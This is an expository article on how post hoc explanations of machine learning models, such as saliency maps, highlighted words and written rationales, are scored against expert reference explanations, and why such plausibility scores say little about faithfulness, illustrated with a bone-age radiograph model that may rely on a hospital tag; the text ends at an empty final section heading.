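# Judging post hoc explanations by agreement with prior knowledge, and what that shows about faithfulness

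## Post hoc explanations and the two ways of judging them

A post hoc explanation is an account of why a machine learning model gave a particular output, produced after the model has been trained. Someone runs a separate procedure on the trained model, or asks it a further question, and gets back a picture, a list of words, a small formula or a few sentences. People want these explanations because the models are so large. A neural network gets from an image to a diagnosis through millions of multiplications, and a list of them would not help anyone understand the diagnosis.

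In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) contrasted post hoc explanation with transparency, which means understanding the mechanism itself, either by following the calculation from input to output or by knowing what each part of the model stands for. A post hoc explanation may give useful information without showing how the model works. Lipton compared it with the reasons people give for their own decisions, since the process that produces the reasons may differ from the one that produced the decision. Post hoc explanation is attractive in practice because developers can train whichever model predicts best and explain it afterwards. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) still uses the term this way, describing post hoc methods as attempts to compute attributions from an already-trained model without changing its training. According to the paper, these methods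 can succeed in principle but are not guaranteed to, because ordinary training does nothing to support them.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, prefers that developers build models people can read directly. She also points out that "explanation" in this field means an account of how a model works, not how the world works. A doctor can explain why the bones in a child's hand look young, but a computer model may have put that child in a young age group for reasons unrelated to bones.

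The *explainer* is the method that produces the explanation. It is separate from the model, and either one can be faulty while the other is sound.

### Four short examples

Many explainers produce a *feature attribution*, which gives each part of the input a number for its importance to the output. A *saliency map* shows these numbers as colours over an image. One common method takes the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel. For a knee radiograph, the gradient measures how much the score for "arthritis" would change if the pixel changed slightly, and the map might show a bright patch over the joint. The map applies only to that image, and Lipton warns that changing a single pixel may give a very different map.

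For text, the same kind of numbers can be shown as highlighted words. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, show a classifier that sorts newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The highlighted words include "Posting" and "Host", which have no connection with either topic.

Those highlights came from LIME, the explainer that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, and LIME works by building a simple stand-in for the model. It makes many altered copies of the case, each with some parts removed, and records the model's output for every copy. Then it fits a simple model, such as a weighted sum, to those outputs, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. The weights are the explanation. In their medical illustration a model predicts flu, and the stand-in gives sneezing and headache weight in favour and the absence of fatigue weight against.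 In symbols, the explanation of a case $x$ is

$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\;\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$$

where $f$ is the model, $g$ is a candidate from a family $G$ of simple models, and $\pi_x$ is the closeness of each altered copy to $x$. The term $\mathcal{L}$ grows as $g$ and $f$ disagree near $x$. For a weighted sum it is the squared difference between their outputs, multiplied by closeness and added up over the copies. The term $\Omega$ grows with the complexity of $g$; for text, it simply caps the number of words. Nothing in the formula refers to what a doctor would expect to see. Expectation comes in afterwards, when people use what they know of the field to accept or reject the prediction, which is how Ribeiro and colleagues meant it to work.

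A written explanation gives reasons in sentences, such as "The growth plates in the hand are still open, which fits a child before puberty." A user can get one by asking a chatbot why it answered as it did. Lipton describes an older arrangement, in which one model chose actions and researchers trained a second model on human players' explanations to put the first model's internal state into words. The second model learned to write explanations like the players', but nothing in its training ensured that they described how the first model made its decisions.

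### A model that reads radiographs

The example from here on is bone age, which radiologists routinely estimate from a radiograph of a child's hand. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) has a model sort these images into five groups, from infancy to after puberty. The medical evidence is in the bones, but a radiograph may also include a tag that identifies the hospital. If one hospital supplied an outsized share of the images for one age group, the tag predicts that group, and a model trained only to reduce its errors can do so by using the tag.

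Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, open with an example of the same problem, in which an engineer receives a trained model that detects knee arthritis and does not know that it relies on a hospital tag. The danger is realistic, since Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found that neural networks could identify, almost without error, which hospital system a chest radiograph came from.

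The tag is a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no proper bearing on the task. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, use the word for the whole decision rule and call the feature a "shortcut feature". They say such a rule does well on test data drawn in the same way as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically, such as images from a hospital with other tags. They also concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". Adebayo and colleagues likewise concede that an expert in the field must finally decide whether a signal is spurious. Calling the tag a shortcut therefore already relies on prior knowledge, meaning what people believe beforehand about which evidence should decide the case.

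Prior knowledge does not settle whether the model uses the tag, which is a question of fact. To have cases where they know the answer, Adebayo and colleagues create a *planted shortcut* by pasting an "MGH" tag on the training radiographs of all the pre-puberty children. After training, they take untagged images that the model does not classify as pre-puberty, add the tag, and count how often the answer changes to "pre-puberty". If more than 85% change, they treat the model as relying on the tag. They call a model normal if the share stays below 10% for every class and every planted signal they use.

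### Plausibility and faithfulness

Suppose an explainer produces a saliency map for the bone-age model. We can judge the map by its plausibility or by its faithfulness, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. *Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation is to people, and *faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. "Reasoning process" is a loose phrase for a neural network, and Jacovi and Goldberg admit that the field has no agreed formal definition of it. A narrower reading is enough for the radiograph: a faithful map marks what the model's output depended on.

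The two properties can combine in four ways.

| The model relied on | The map marks | Plausible to a radiologist? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bone | Bone | Yes | Yes |
| Tag | Bone | Yes | No |
| Tag | Tag | No | Yes |
| Bone | Tag | No | No |

If the model relies on the tag but the map marks the bone, the radiologist sees her own reasoning in the map and has no reason to object. Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine*, note that such an explanation may deceive users about how the model behaves. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who takes an explanation of a model's reoffending prediction to be the model's real reasons. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that setting.

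When the model relies on the tag and the map marks the tag, the map looks absurd to a radiologist, but it is the one the engineer most needs. A faithful but implausible explanation does not always expose a fault, though. The model might have picked up a change in the soft tissue that tracks age but that radiologists have never used. Geirhos and colleagues observe that in medicine people may want a model to improve on human performance, in which case matching the human decision rule is not the aim.

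The same split occurs in text. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, imagine a review that calls a film about the history of Iran interesting but disappointingly short. A two-stage system classifies the review as negative. Its first stage has learned to pick out the words that people would mark, and its second stage receives only those words. The word "Iran" leads the first stage towards a negative verdict, and it then passes on "disappointed". The highlighted word is a faithful explanation in one narrow sense, since the second stage received nothing else. But it is wrong about why the system gave its verdict, even though most readers would find it reasonable.

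Jacovi and Goldberg credit the distinction to two earlier papers. In one of them, *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, Herman (2017) separated "descriptive" explanations, which match the model as closely as their form allows, from "persuasive" ones, which give up some of that match to suit the user's preferences or knowledge. People trust models more when the models fit their expectations, so Herman worried that explanations could score well in studies that rely on users' judgments because they resemble users' mistaken expectations. Jacovi and Goldberg's reference list marks this paper as withdrawn, but both of their own papers cite it.

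The other credited source is *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019), a reply in a dispute over attention weights, the numbers that set how much each word contributes in some language networks. Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace had argued that these weights do not explain a prediction, because very different weights can lead to the same one. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that the answer depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one. For the plausible kind, they drew on Rudin and on Mark Riedl, who likened it to the stories people invent to justify what they have already done. Jacovi and Goldberg trace the older term "faithful interpretability" to a 1985 volume on the foundations of mathematics and credit Ribeiro and colleagues with reinforcing it.

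"Convincing" can mean two things. An engineer who has met tag-reading models before may find a map that marks the tag entirely believable as an account of the model, while agreeing with the radiologist that a tag is no evidence of age. Rizzo and colleagues define plausibility in the engineer's sense, as fit with the user's understanding of how the model works. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations* reports that researchers often measure plausibility by how closely the model's highlights resemble those that people have marked. People usually mark what *ought* to decide the case, so this kind of agreement score measures plausibility in the radiologist's sense.

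No short explanation can be completely faithful. Rudin argues that a completely faithful explanation would equal the model, and then nobody would need the model. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use. A saliency map can also be accurate but leave out most of what matters. Rudin objects that these maps show which parts of an image a network uses but not how it uses them. For example, a map that correctly marks the growth plates does not show a doctor whether the model treats an open plate as a sign of youth or of age.

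### Fidelity, and whether the answer is right

*Fidelity* here means how well a simple stand-in imitates the outputs of the model it explains, as Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) define it in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*. They measure it like accuracy, but against the model's answers instead of the true ones. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) also defines fidelity by the model's predictions. Some writers use the word more broadly, as a synonym for faithfulness. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) defines it as agreement with the model's underlying mechanisms, which is close to what this field more often calls faithfulness.

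The radiograph example shows the gap between the two. Suppose the hospital that tags its images also uses an older machine that makes all of them slightly darker than the rest. A stand-in that uses only brightness could then match a tag-reading model on every image in the collection. Its fidelity would be 100%, but its explanation of the model would be false. The error would show only when someone cropped out a tag and left the image dark. Rudin gives a higher-stakes case, in which a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in the data. A stand-in built on race could reproduce the predictions fairly well. The resulting explanation would be that the model predicts a defendant's rearrest because he is black, even though race is not among the model's inputs.

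Whether the model's answer is correct is separate from whether the explanation is plausible or faithful. A model that reads the tag will be right about an eight-year-old from the hospital that supplied the pre-puberty images and wrong about a sixteen-year-old boy from the same hospital. A map that marks the tag is faithful in both cases. In their second paper, Jacovi and Goldberg define plausibility so that an explanation can be convincing whether or not the model is correct, and whether or not the explanation is faithful.

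Some people doubt that faithfulness deserves so much weight. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) argues that explanations can benefit users without replicating a system's exact reasoning, for instance by improving the joint performance of clinicians and AI, or by helping users tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. This defence is fair when the goal is better decisions and somebody measures the decisions. It is less useful to the engineer who wants to know whether the knee model uses the tag, and the paper acknowledges that post hoc explanations may not reliably detect this.

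She has only the map to go on. If it marks the bone, she could be looking at a model that relies on the bone, paired with a good explainer, or a model that relies on the tag, paired with a bad one. The map would look the same in both cases. The explainer might also mark the bone whatever the model relied on, since Rudin remarks that saliency maps tend to highlight edges, and a radiograph of a hand has many. When an explanation matches what experts expect, what can we learn about the explainer and about the model, and when can we learn nothing about either?

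## How an explanation is scored against prior knowledge

Before a saliency map from the bone-age model can be scored, someone has to specify where the evidence for a child's age should be. A radiologist might outline the growth plates on every test image. Her outlines are a *reference explanation*, which is prior knowledge in a form that a computer can compare with the map. The *agreement score* measures how closely the map matches the reference explanation. The score is simple to calculate, but several choices made beforehand can change it a good deal.

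### Getting a reference explanation

In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) sorted the evaluation methods in 362 publications into 41 groups. Their German research centre, DFKI, publishes the result as an online catalogue. According to the catalogue, researchers sometimes ask annotators to justify a decision or highlight the features they consider relevant. Otherwise, researchers reuse annotations made for another purpose, such as boxes around objects.

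Medical datasets often come with marks of this kind. IDRiD, a dataset for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, has masks that mark haemorrhages and other lesions pixel by pixel. *Explainable Diabetic Retinopathy Classification Using Vision Foundation Models* (2026) calls comparison with such masks more rigorous than having clinicians inspect the maps, because clinicians' opinions vary. It adds that a match in location does not establish causal faithfulness. DDR, another dataset for the same disease, has rectangular boxes around the lesions in 757 images.

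A reference can also come from where experts look. *Comparison of clinical geneticist and computer visual attention in assessing genetic conditions* tracked clinicians' eyes as they viewed pictures of people with genetic conditions, then compared heat maps of their gaze with a classifier's saliency maps.

For text, the reference is usually a *rationale*, a set of words or passages that people marked as the reasons for a label. *The FIX Benchmark* (Jin, Havaldar and colleagues, 2024) describes ERASER as a popular benchmark that brings together text datasets of human decisions and rationales. In HateXplain, a dataset of social media posts, annotators label each post as hateful, offensive or neither, and mark the words that led them to call it hateful or offensive.

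Sometimes experts cannot supply a clear reference. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* deals with glaucoma, which specialists usually diagnose from the patient's history and several tests together. They have no reliable biomarker, so they cannot easily say which part of a retinal image matters most, and the study had to evaluate its saliency maps another way.

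Researchers can also use a planted shortcut as the reference. The formulas below still apply, but DFKI then treats the score as evidence of faithfulness instead of plausibility.

### Putting both explanations in the same form

A mask marks each pixel as important or not, while a saliency map gives each pixel a number, so researchers have to put the two in the same form before comparing them. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023), a critique of agreement scoring, describes the usual method. Researchers reduce the human explanation to a set of important features, then do the same to the machine's explanation. For a saliency map, they keep the pixels above a chosen threshold. For text, they might keep the three words with the highest numbers.

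*Saliency Map and Deep Learning in Binary Classification of Brain Tumours* reports that one fixed threshold would not work for its maps, because the right value depends on the network. The researchers used Otsu's method instead, which sets a threshold for each map from the map's own pixel values.

They also have to decide which output to explain. In the genetics study, every map explains the correct diagnosis, even for images that the model got wrong. DFKI's catalogue, by contrast, repeats advice to score only cases that the model gets right with enough confidence, so that the model's mistakes do not lower the explainer's score. A program then scores each case and averages the results.

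### The formulas, worked on one review

Suppose a model reads the review "A dull plot but the acting is superb throughout" and labels it positive. When asked for the reasons, people mark "acting" and "superb". The explainer gives the nine words these numbers: "superb" 0.40, "the" 0.16, "throughout" 0.12, "acting" 0.10, "dull" 0.08, "plot" 0.06, "but" 0.04, "is" 0.03 and "a" 0.01.

Call the reference $R$ = {acting, superb}, and let $E$ = {superb, the, throughout} be the explainer's top three words. They share one word. *Precision* is the share of the explainer's words that people also marked, and *recall* is the share of people's words that the explainer found:

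$$\text{precision}=\frac{|E\cap R|}{|E|}=\frac{1}{3},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{|E\cap R|}{|R|}=\frac{1}{2}$$

*F1* combines them in a way that stays low if either is low:

$$F_1=\frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}=0.4$$

*Intersection over union*, or IoU, divides the number of shared words by the number of words that appear in either set:

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{|E\cap R|}{|E\cup R|}=\frac{1}{4}=0.25$$

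For images, the same formulas use pixel counts. *Inconsistency between Human Observation and Deep Learning Models*, a study of CT scans used to diagnose drowning after death, calls precision "saliency cover" and recall "ground truth cover". It treats a map as consistent with the annotation if their IoU is at least 0.5. *Fusion-Based Brain Tumor Classification Using Deep Learning and Explainable AI* (2025) reports IoU and the Dice coefficient, which is the same as F1. On any single case, F1 equals $2\,\text{IoU}/(1+\text{IoU})$, so the two scores are not independent evidence.

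The *pointing game* uses only the feature with the highest number. If $a_i$ is the explainer's number for feature $i$, the score for one case is

$$\text{hit}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \arg\max_i a_i\in R\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The top-ranked word here is "superb", so this case counts as a hit. The explainer's hit rate is the fraction of cases that are hits. Only the top-ranked word counts, so ranking "the" above "acting" doesn't lower the score.

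A researcher can avoid the threshold by adding up the attribution that falls inside the reference:

$$\text{share inside}=\frac{\sum_{i\in R}a_i}{\sum_i a_i}=\frac{0.40+0.10}{1.00}=0.50$$

DFKI lists such sums as particularly common. The formula assumes that no number is negative, but many explainers assign negative numbers to features that count against the output. The researcher must then either drop those numbers or ignore their sign.

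*Rank correlation* suits a reference that is itself graded. Suppose people rank all nine words from most to least important as superb, acting, dull, plot, throughout, but, is, the, a. If $d_i$ is the difference between a word's place in their ranking and its place in the explainer's, Spearman's formula for $n$ words without ties gives

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}=1-\frac{6\times 54}{9\times 80}=0.55$$

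A value of 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse order. The word "the", which people put eighth and the explainer put second, accounts for 36 of the 54. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) note in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* that other researchers have criticised both Spearman's measure and Kendall's tau, a common alternative.

The same explanation has scored 0.25, 0.4, 0.5, 0.55 and a perfect hit. All of these scores are correct, but a reader who sees only one could get a very different impression of the explainer depending on which one it is.

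Nauta and colleagues found that researchers often scored written explanations with BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how many words and short phrases a text shares with a reference text. An explanation that gives the expected reason in different words therefore scores poorly.

### FIX: scoring groups of features

Single pixels and words mean little to most experts. A surgeon thinks about organs, and an astronomer studying a map of matter in the universe thinks about clusters and voids. Jin and colleagues therefore built FIX (Features Interpretable to eXperts) to score groups of pixels, words or measurements. It covers six datasets from cosmology, psychology and medicine, including chest X-rays.

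Each group first gets a score between 0 and 1, called ExpertAlign. For the chest X-rays and for images from gallbladder surgery, experts have outlined the structures that matter, and a group's score is its IoU with whichever outline it matches best. The other four datasets have no such outlines, so experts specified a formula for judging a group. Each feature then receives a score of its own, which is the average ExpertAlign of the groups that contain it, or 0 if no group does. If $s_1$ to $s_d$ are these scores for the $d$ features of the input, FIXScore is their average:

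$$\text{FIXScore}=\frac{s_1+s_2+\dots+s_d}{d}$$

In the film review, suppose an expert has marked two groups, {dull, plot} and {acting, superb}, and a method produces {dull, plot} and {superb, the, throughout}. The method's first group matches exactly and scores 1. The second scores 0.25, as before. Two words then score 1, three score 0.25 and four score 0, so the FIXScore is 2.75/9, or about 0.31. The expert's own groups would score only 4/9, because they leave out five words. Jin and colleagues' proof that the experts' groups score 1 requires those groups to cover the whole input.

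Repeating a group cannot raise a perfect score, and adding a good group in a part of the input that no other group covers always raises the score. Jin and colleagues report that popular ways of forming groups align poorly with expert knowledge. The FIXScore formula includes neither the model nor its output, so a low score does not show that any explanation was wrong about a model.

### T-FIX: scoring written explanations

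*T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to explanations that language models write in prose. Prose has no pixels to outline, so the reference explanation is a list of criteria for each task, written once and reused for every case. One criterion for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is that age over 65 raises the risk of rapid deterioration. An AI research tool drafted the lists from the literature, and ten experts across the three fields then corrected them, leaving about 90% of the criteria unchanged.

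A second language model, the evaluator, scores the explanation. In the first stage, *claim extraction*, it splits the explanation into separate claims and merges duplicates, so that repeating a claim does not raise the score. In the *filtering* stage, it removes claims that the input does not support or that are irrelevant to the answer. About 77% of claims remain.

The evaluator then *groups* the claims related to each criterion and labels each group as a complete match (1), a partial match (0.5) or no match (0). Claims need grouping because some criteria require several facts. For example, a fast heartbeat alone does not meet the criteria for SIRS, a body-wide inflammatory response that doctors use as a warning of sepsis.

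The last stage is *aggregation*. Each claim takes the highest score among the groups it belongs to, and claims that the evaluator filtered out or could not group take 0. For an explanation with $n$ claims,

$$\text{T-FIXscore}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{k\in K[i]}\text{ExpertAlign}(k)$$

where $K[i]$ is the set of criteria whose groups contain claim $i$. Suppose a model predicts sepsis because the patient has a high temperature, has a fast heartbeat, is 37 years old and looks distressed. If the evaluator accepts the first two claims together as a complete match for SIRS, each scores 1. The patient's age does not fit the criterion about old age and scores 0. If the record does not mention distress, that claim scores 0 too, and the explanation gets 0.5.

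This score works like precision and has no counterpart to recall. An explanation with a single claim scores 1 if that claim fully matches one criterion, even if the explanation leaves out everything else a doctor would want to know.

Havaldar and colleagues tested six models in January 2026, including GPT-5.2 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 100 cases from each of seven tasks. Developers have since released stronger models, so the scores describe an earlier generation. Across models and four ways of prompting, average scores ranged from 0.54 to 0.92 in cosmology and psychology, 0.51 to 0.77 for gallbladder surgery, 0.22 to 0.68 for predicting cardiac arrest, and 0.30 to 0.56 for sepsis. Asking the models to reason step by step or to question themselves did not reliably raise scores.

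Most correlations between the explanation scores and the models' accuracy were small or statistically insignificant. When asked simply to answer and explain, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly identified only 8% of the objects in the supernova task, yet its explanations scored 0.78. This suggests that a model can discuss light curves much as an astronomer would and still misidentify the object.

Havaldar and colleagues discuss faithfulness only briefly. In the introduction, they list it with plausibility as a standard quality of explanations, and call such qualities necessary but insufficient for expert users. They present "expert alignment" as a further quality, and define it by the claims that an explanation *states*. None of the four stages tests whether the model relied on those claims. The evaluator can check that the patient had a high temperature, and can judge from the text whether the temperature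 is relevant to the answer, but it cannot tell whether the answer would have changed had the temperature been normal. Havaldar and colleagues also suggest that a poorly aligned explanation may rest on spurious features. That conclusion applies to the model only if the explanation is faithful.

### How common the practice is

Nauta and colleagues reviewed 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced a way of explaining models. A third offered only examples that looked convincing, and 181 (58%) included some quantitative evaluation. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* reports that 68 of those 181 (37.6%) used plausibility, more than used any of the other eleven criteria in the review.

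The figure of 68 may be slightly too high. Nauta and colleagues list 62 papers that compare explanations with domain knowledge and 10 that compare explainers with one another. Four papers are on both lists, which leaves 68. If the figure came from combining these lists, six of the papers never used human knowledge as the reference. The lists also draw on 49 papers that apply or test existing explainers and are not among the 312. Even so, roughly a third of the papers that reported numbers scored agreement with prior knowledge.

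A newer survey covers more papers but did not count agreement scores separately. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to answer yes-or-no questions about 617 papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. The model agreed with the researchers on 88% of the 25 answers they spot-checked. By this count, 56% of the papers claimed to test faithfulness and 11% included a study with users. The 56% figure suggests that researchers now pay more attention to faithfulness, but it does not measure the quality of their tests.

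Practice outside those papers looks different. Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explainers. Of these, 44% had compared explanations with expert knowledge, 38% had used sanity checks, 35% had used quantitative metrics and 12% had used user studies. Almost a quarter had not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* cites an earlier study in which 8 of 25 practitioners chose an explainer for its plausibility.

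Direct tests with people are much rarer in the wider literature. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) found human evaluations in 0.7% of papers. Its keyword search probably missed some, which may partly explain why this share is lower than the 11% at the leading conferences. Either way, the annotations in a dataset are often the only human judgment in an evaluation.

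### What moves the score while the model stays the same

The threshold alone can decide whether an explanation passes. The table uses the same film review, model and nine numbers as before, and changes only how many top words count as the explanation.

| Words kept | Precision | Recall | F1 | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
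| 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.40 |

If the pass mark for IoU is 0.5, the explanation passes with one or four words and fails with two, three or five. A similar problem arose with images in the genetics study. The classifier's maps usually had many more positive pixels than the clinicians' heat maps, and the researchers warn that such a mismatch makes comparisons unreliable. *Human and computer attention in assessing genetic conditions*, an earlier version of the study, reports IoU at both a low and a high threshold, so readers can at least see how much the results depend on the threshold.

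The score also depends on the size of the target. In the DDR eye images, the boxes around microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in blood vessels, have a median width of 2.5 pixels after the images are scaled to 512 by 512. A bright patch 50 pixels square, centred on a square box of that width, would have an IoU of 0.0025. If an annotator instead outlines the whole hand on a bone-age radiograph, and the hand fills 60% of the image, a useless map that marks every pixel would score 0.6 and pass.

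In the pointing game, the chance hit rate depends on the size of the target. *Toward Reliable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* gives this rate for the DDR images as the share of the image that the boxes cover, which is 0.09% for microaneurysms and 1.62% for all lesion types together. A hit rate of 10% would be far above chance on these images but far below it on the hand, where random pointing succeeds 60% of the time. The study also reports a more lenient version that accepts any point within 15 pixels of a lesion. For a single box 2.5 pixels wide, this enlarges the target from about 6 to about 860 pixels in area, so the lenient version needs its own chance rate.

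Chance also affects scores on short texts. The explainer's three words had an F1 of 0.4 on the film review. Three words drawn at random from the nine would score at least that high 58% of the time, because they need to include only one of the two words that people marked.

The score also depends on who supplies the reference explanation. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, point out that people explain the same decision differently, especially when the task is ambiguous, as in judging hate speech. A single reference doesn't capture that variation. Suppose a second reader of the review marks the phrase "superb throughout", and a third marks "dull", "plot" and "superb" because the verdict depends on weighing the plot against the acting. Both choices are sensible. The explainer's three words have an F1 of 0.8 against the second reader's choice and 0.33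 against the third's. Only "superb" was marked by at least two of the three readers, and using it alone as the reference gives an F1 of 0.5.

The judgment also depends on the evaluator's expertise. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which may convince a layperson while a doctor sees that the reasoning is flawed. T-FIX allows for such differences by letting users replace its criteria with their own. The score then depends explicitly on whose criteria are used, so two hospitals could score the same explanation differently.

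T-FIX's evaluator can also vary. Pairs of machine learning doctoral students, all co-authors of the paper, checked the pipeline's output on 35 cases. On average, they rated 92% of its alignment labels as accurate. Agreement between the two judges was weaker, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.4 for both the grouping and the alignment labels. Kappa is 0 when people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly.

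Havaldar and colleagues also replaced the evaluator. On the cosmology task with maps of matter, GPT-5.2 Pro's average score was 0.90 with GPT-5-mini as evaluator and 0.65 with a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They conclude that the ranking of models stays largely consistent. That is fair for the cosmology maps, where the two Claude models came last with all three evaluators. The gallbladder surgery results fit it less well, since GPT-5.2 Pro came first of six with Qwen as evaluator and last with GPT-5-mini.

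## What agreement with prior knowledge is evidence of

Suppose the saliency map for one radiograph has an IoU of only 0.1 with the growth plates that the radiologist outlined. That score could have at least three causes, and it doesn't distinguish between them. The model may have relied on the hospital tag, in which case the map could be accurate. The explainer may have put the bright patch in the wrong place. Or the model and the explainer may both be working well, and the radiologist's outlines may leave out something that reveals a child's age.

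In symbols, the score for an image $x$ is

$$\text{score}(x)=\text{sim}\big(e(f,x),\,R(x)\big)$$

where $f$ is the model, $e$ is the explainer, $R(x)$ is the reference explanation and sim is a measure of agreement such as IoU. A researcher knows the image and the formula. She usually does not know whether the model uses good evidence, whether the explainer describes the model accurately, or whether the reference covers all the good evidence. That makes three unknowns and one number.

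### Who is to blame for a mismatch

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, faced this problem while designing integrated gradients, an explainer that adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. They considered having people draw a box around each object and measuring how much of the attribution fell inside it. But their map for a photograph of a cabbage butterfly also marked the leaf. The explainer could have been wrong, or the network could have learned that leaves often come with butterflies. They could not think of an experiment that would distinguish a fault in the model from a fault in the explainer, so they judged explainers by mathematical axioms instead. One axiom says that if an input differs from the blank starting point in a single feature and gets a different output, that feature must receive a nonzero attribution.

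*Neural Network Attributions* (2019) states that when a heat map looks wrong to someone who knows the field, nobody can tell whether the explainer produced an artefact or the network learned poorly. In *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, Akhavan Rahnama (2023) named this difficulty the blame problem and found it in most methods for evaluating explanations of single cases. Studies that compare explanations with human ones assume that a close match means an accurate explanation, but they do not check whether the model solves the task as people do. If it doesn't, the explainer is blamed for the model's unusual method.

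The same explainers can score very differently when the model and the task change. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* compares maps from twelve explainers on two kinds of MRI scan. The maps agreed significantly better with people's lesion masks when the models were grading brain tumours than when they were classifying knee lesions. The brain models averaged 89% accuracy and the knee models 70%, and the paper suggests that the harder task and weaker models may explain the gap in agreement. The masks also differed between the two tasks, which could account for some of it.

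The reference can also be wrong. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) gives the example of a model that recognises bullmastiffs. Raters who know little about dogs may prefer a map that highlights general dog features to one that highlights what distinguishes bullmastiffs from other breeds. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), a paper on hate speech, weights each word in its reference by how much the annotators agreed on it. This keeps one person's choice from deciding the score, but it cannot correct a mistake that most annotators share. The paper measures faithfulness separately, by weakening the highlighted words and recording the effect on the prediction.

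*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that nobody can observe a language model's decision process directly. Researchers therefore cannot compare an explanation with the model's real reasons, so they test faithfulness with proxies. These proxies rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

### Sensible and odd models

Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, worked out what an agreement score would show for different combinations of model and explanation. They call a model plausible when it works in a way that people find reasonable, such as looking at an object to name it. The table uses "sensible" for such a model, "odd" for any other model, and "plausible" only for explanations. The table assumes that the reference is sound.

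| Model | Explanation | Score according to Wang and Wang | Scores that can occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | Faithful | High | High |
| Sensible | Unfaithful | Low | Low or high |
| Odd | Faithful | Low | Low |
| Odd | Unfaithful | Uncertain | Low or high |

The entry for an unfaithful explanation of a sensible model needs correcting, because such an explanation can still score high. Suppose the bone-age model estimates age from the growth plates in the fingers, the map marks the growth plates at the wrist, and the radiologist outlined both. The map is wrong about the model but lies entirely inside her outlines. Wang and Wang themselves note that an edge detector would do well in the pointing game, even though it ignores the model.

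With this correction, a high score is possible in three of the four cases, and a low score is also possible in three. Dembinsky and colleagues give a slightly simpler illustration, in which a sensible-looking map means that the model and the explainer are both right or both wrong, and an odd-looking map means that only one of them failed. But if the model reads the tag and the explainer marks an empty corner of the radiograph, both have failed and the map still looks odd. Even so, they are right to warn that someone who judges by appearance may lose trust in a good model or, worse, gain trust in a bad one.

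Wang and Wang also tested a case where they knew the explanation was accurate. They trained a simple linear model to recognise handwritten digits. In this model, each pixel's contribution to the score for a digit is its weight times its brightness, so the explanation can be exact. The pixel with the largest contribution fell inside the box around the digit every time, a hit rate of 100% in the pointing game. They then changed the weights for the top left pixel so that it made the largest contribution to the score for every digit. Accuracy stayed at 79.51%, but the hit rate fell to 0%.

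However, the altered pixel in this example adds the same amount to the score for every digit, so it never affects which digit wins. An explanation that includes the pixel is therefore faithful as an account of why the score for "7" is high, but irrelevant to why the model chose "7" over "1".

Wang and Wang conclude from this test that people should attribute a mismatch with prior knowledge to the model, and that the purpose of explanations is to find such mismatches. This is right for their linear model, because the explanation was exact by construction. A saliency map of a deep network isn't guaranteed to be exact, so an engineer using one cannot rule out the explainer as the cause of a mismatch.

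### When agreement supports faithfulness

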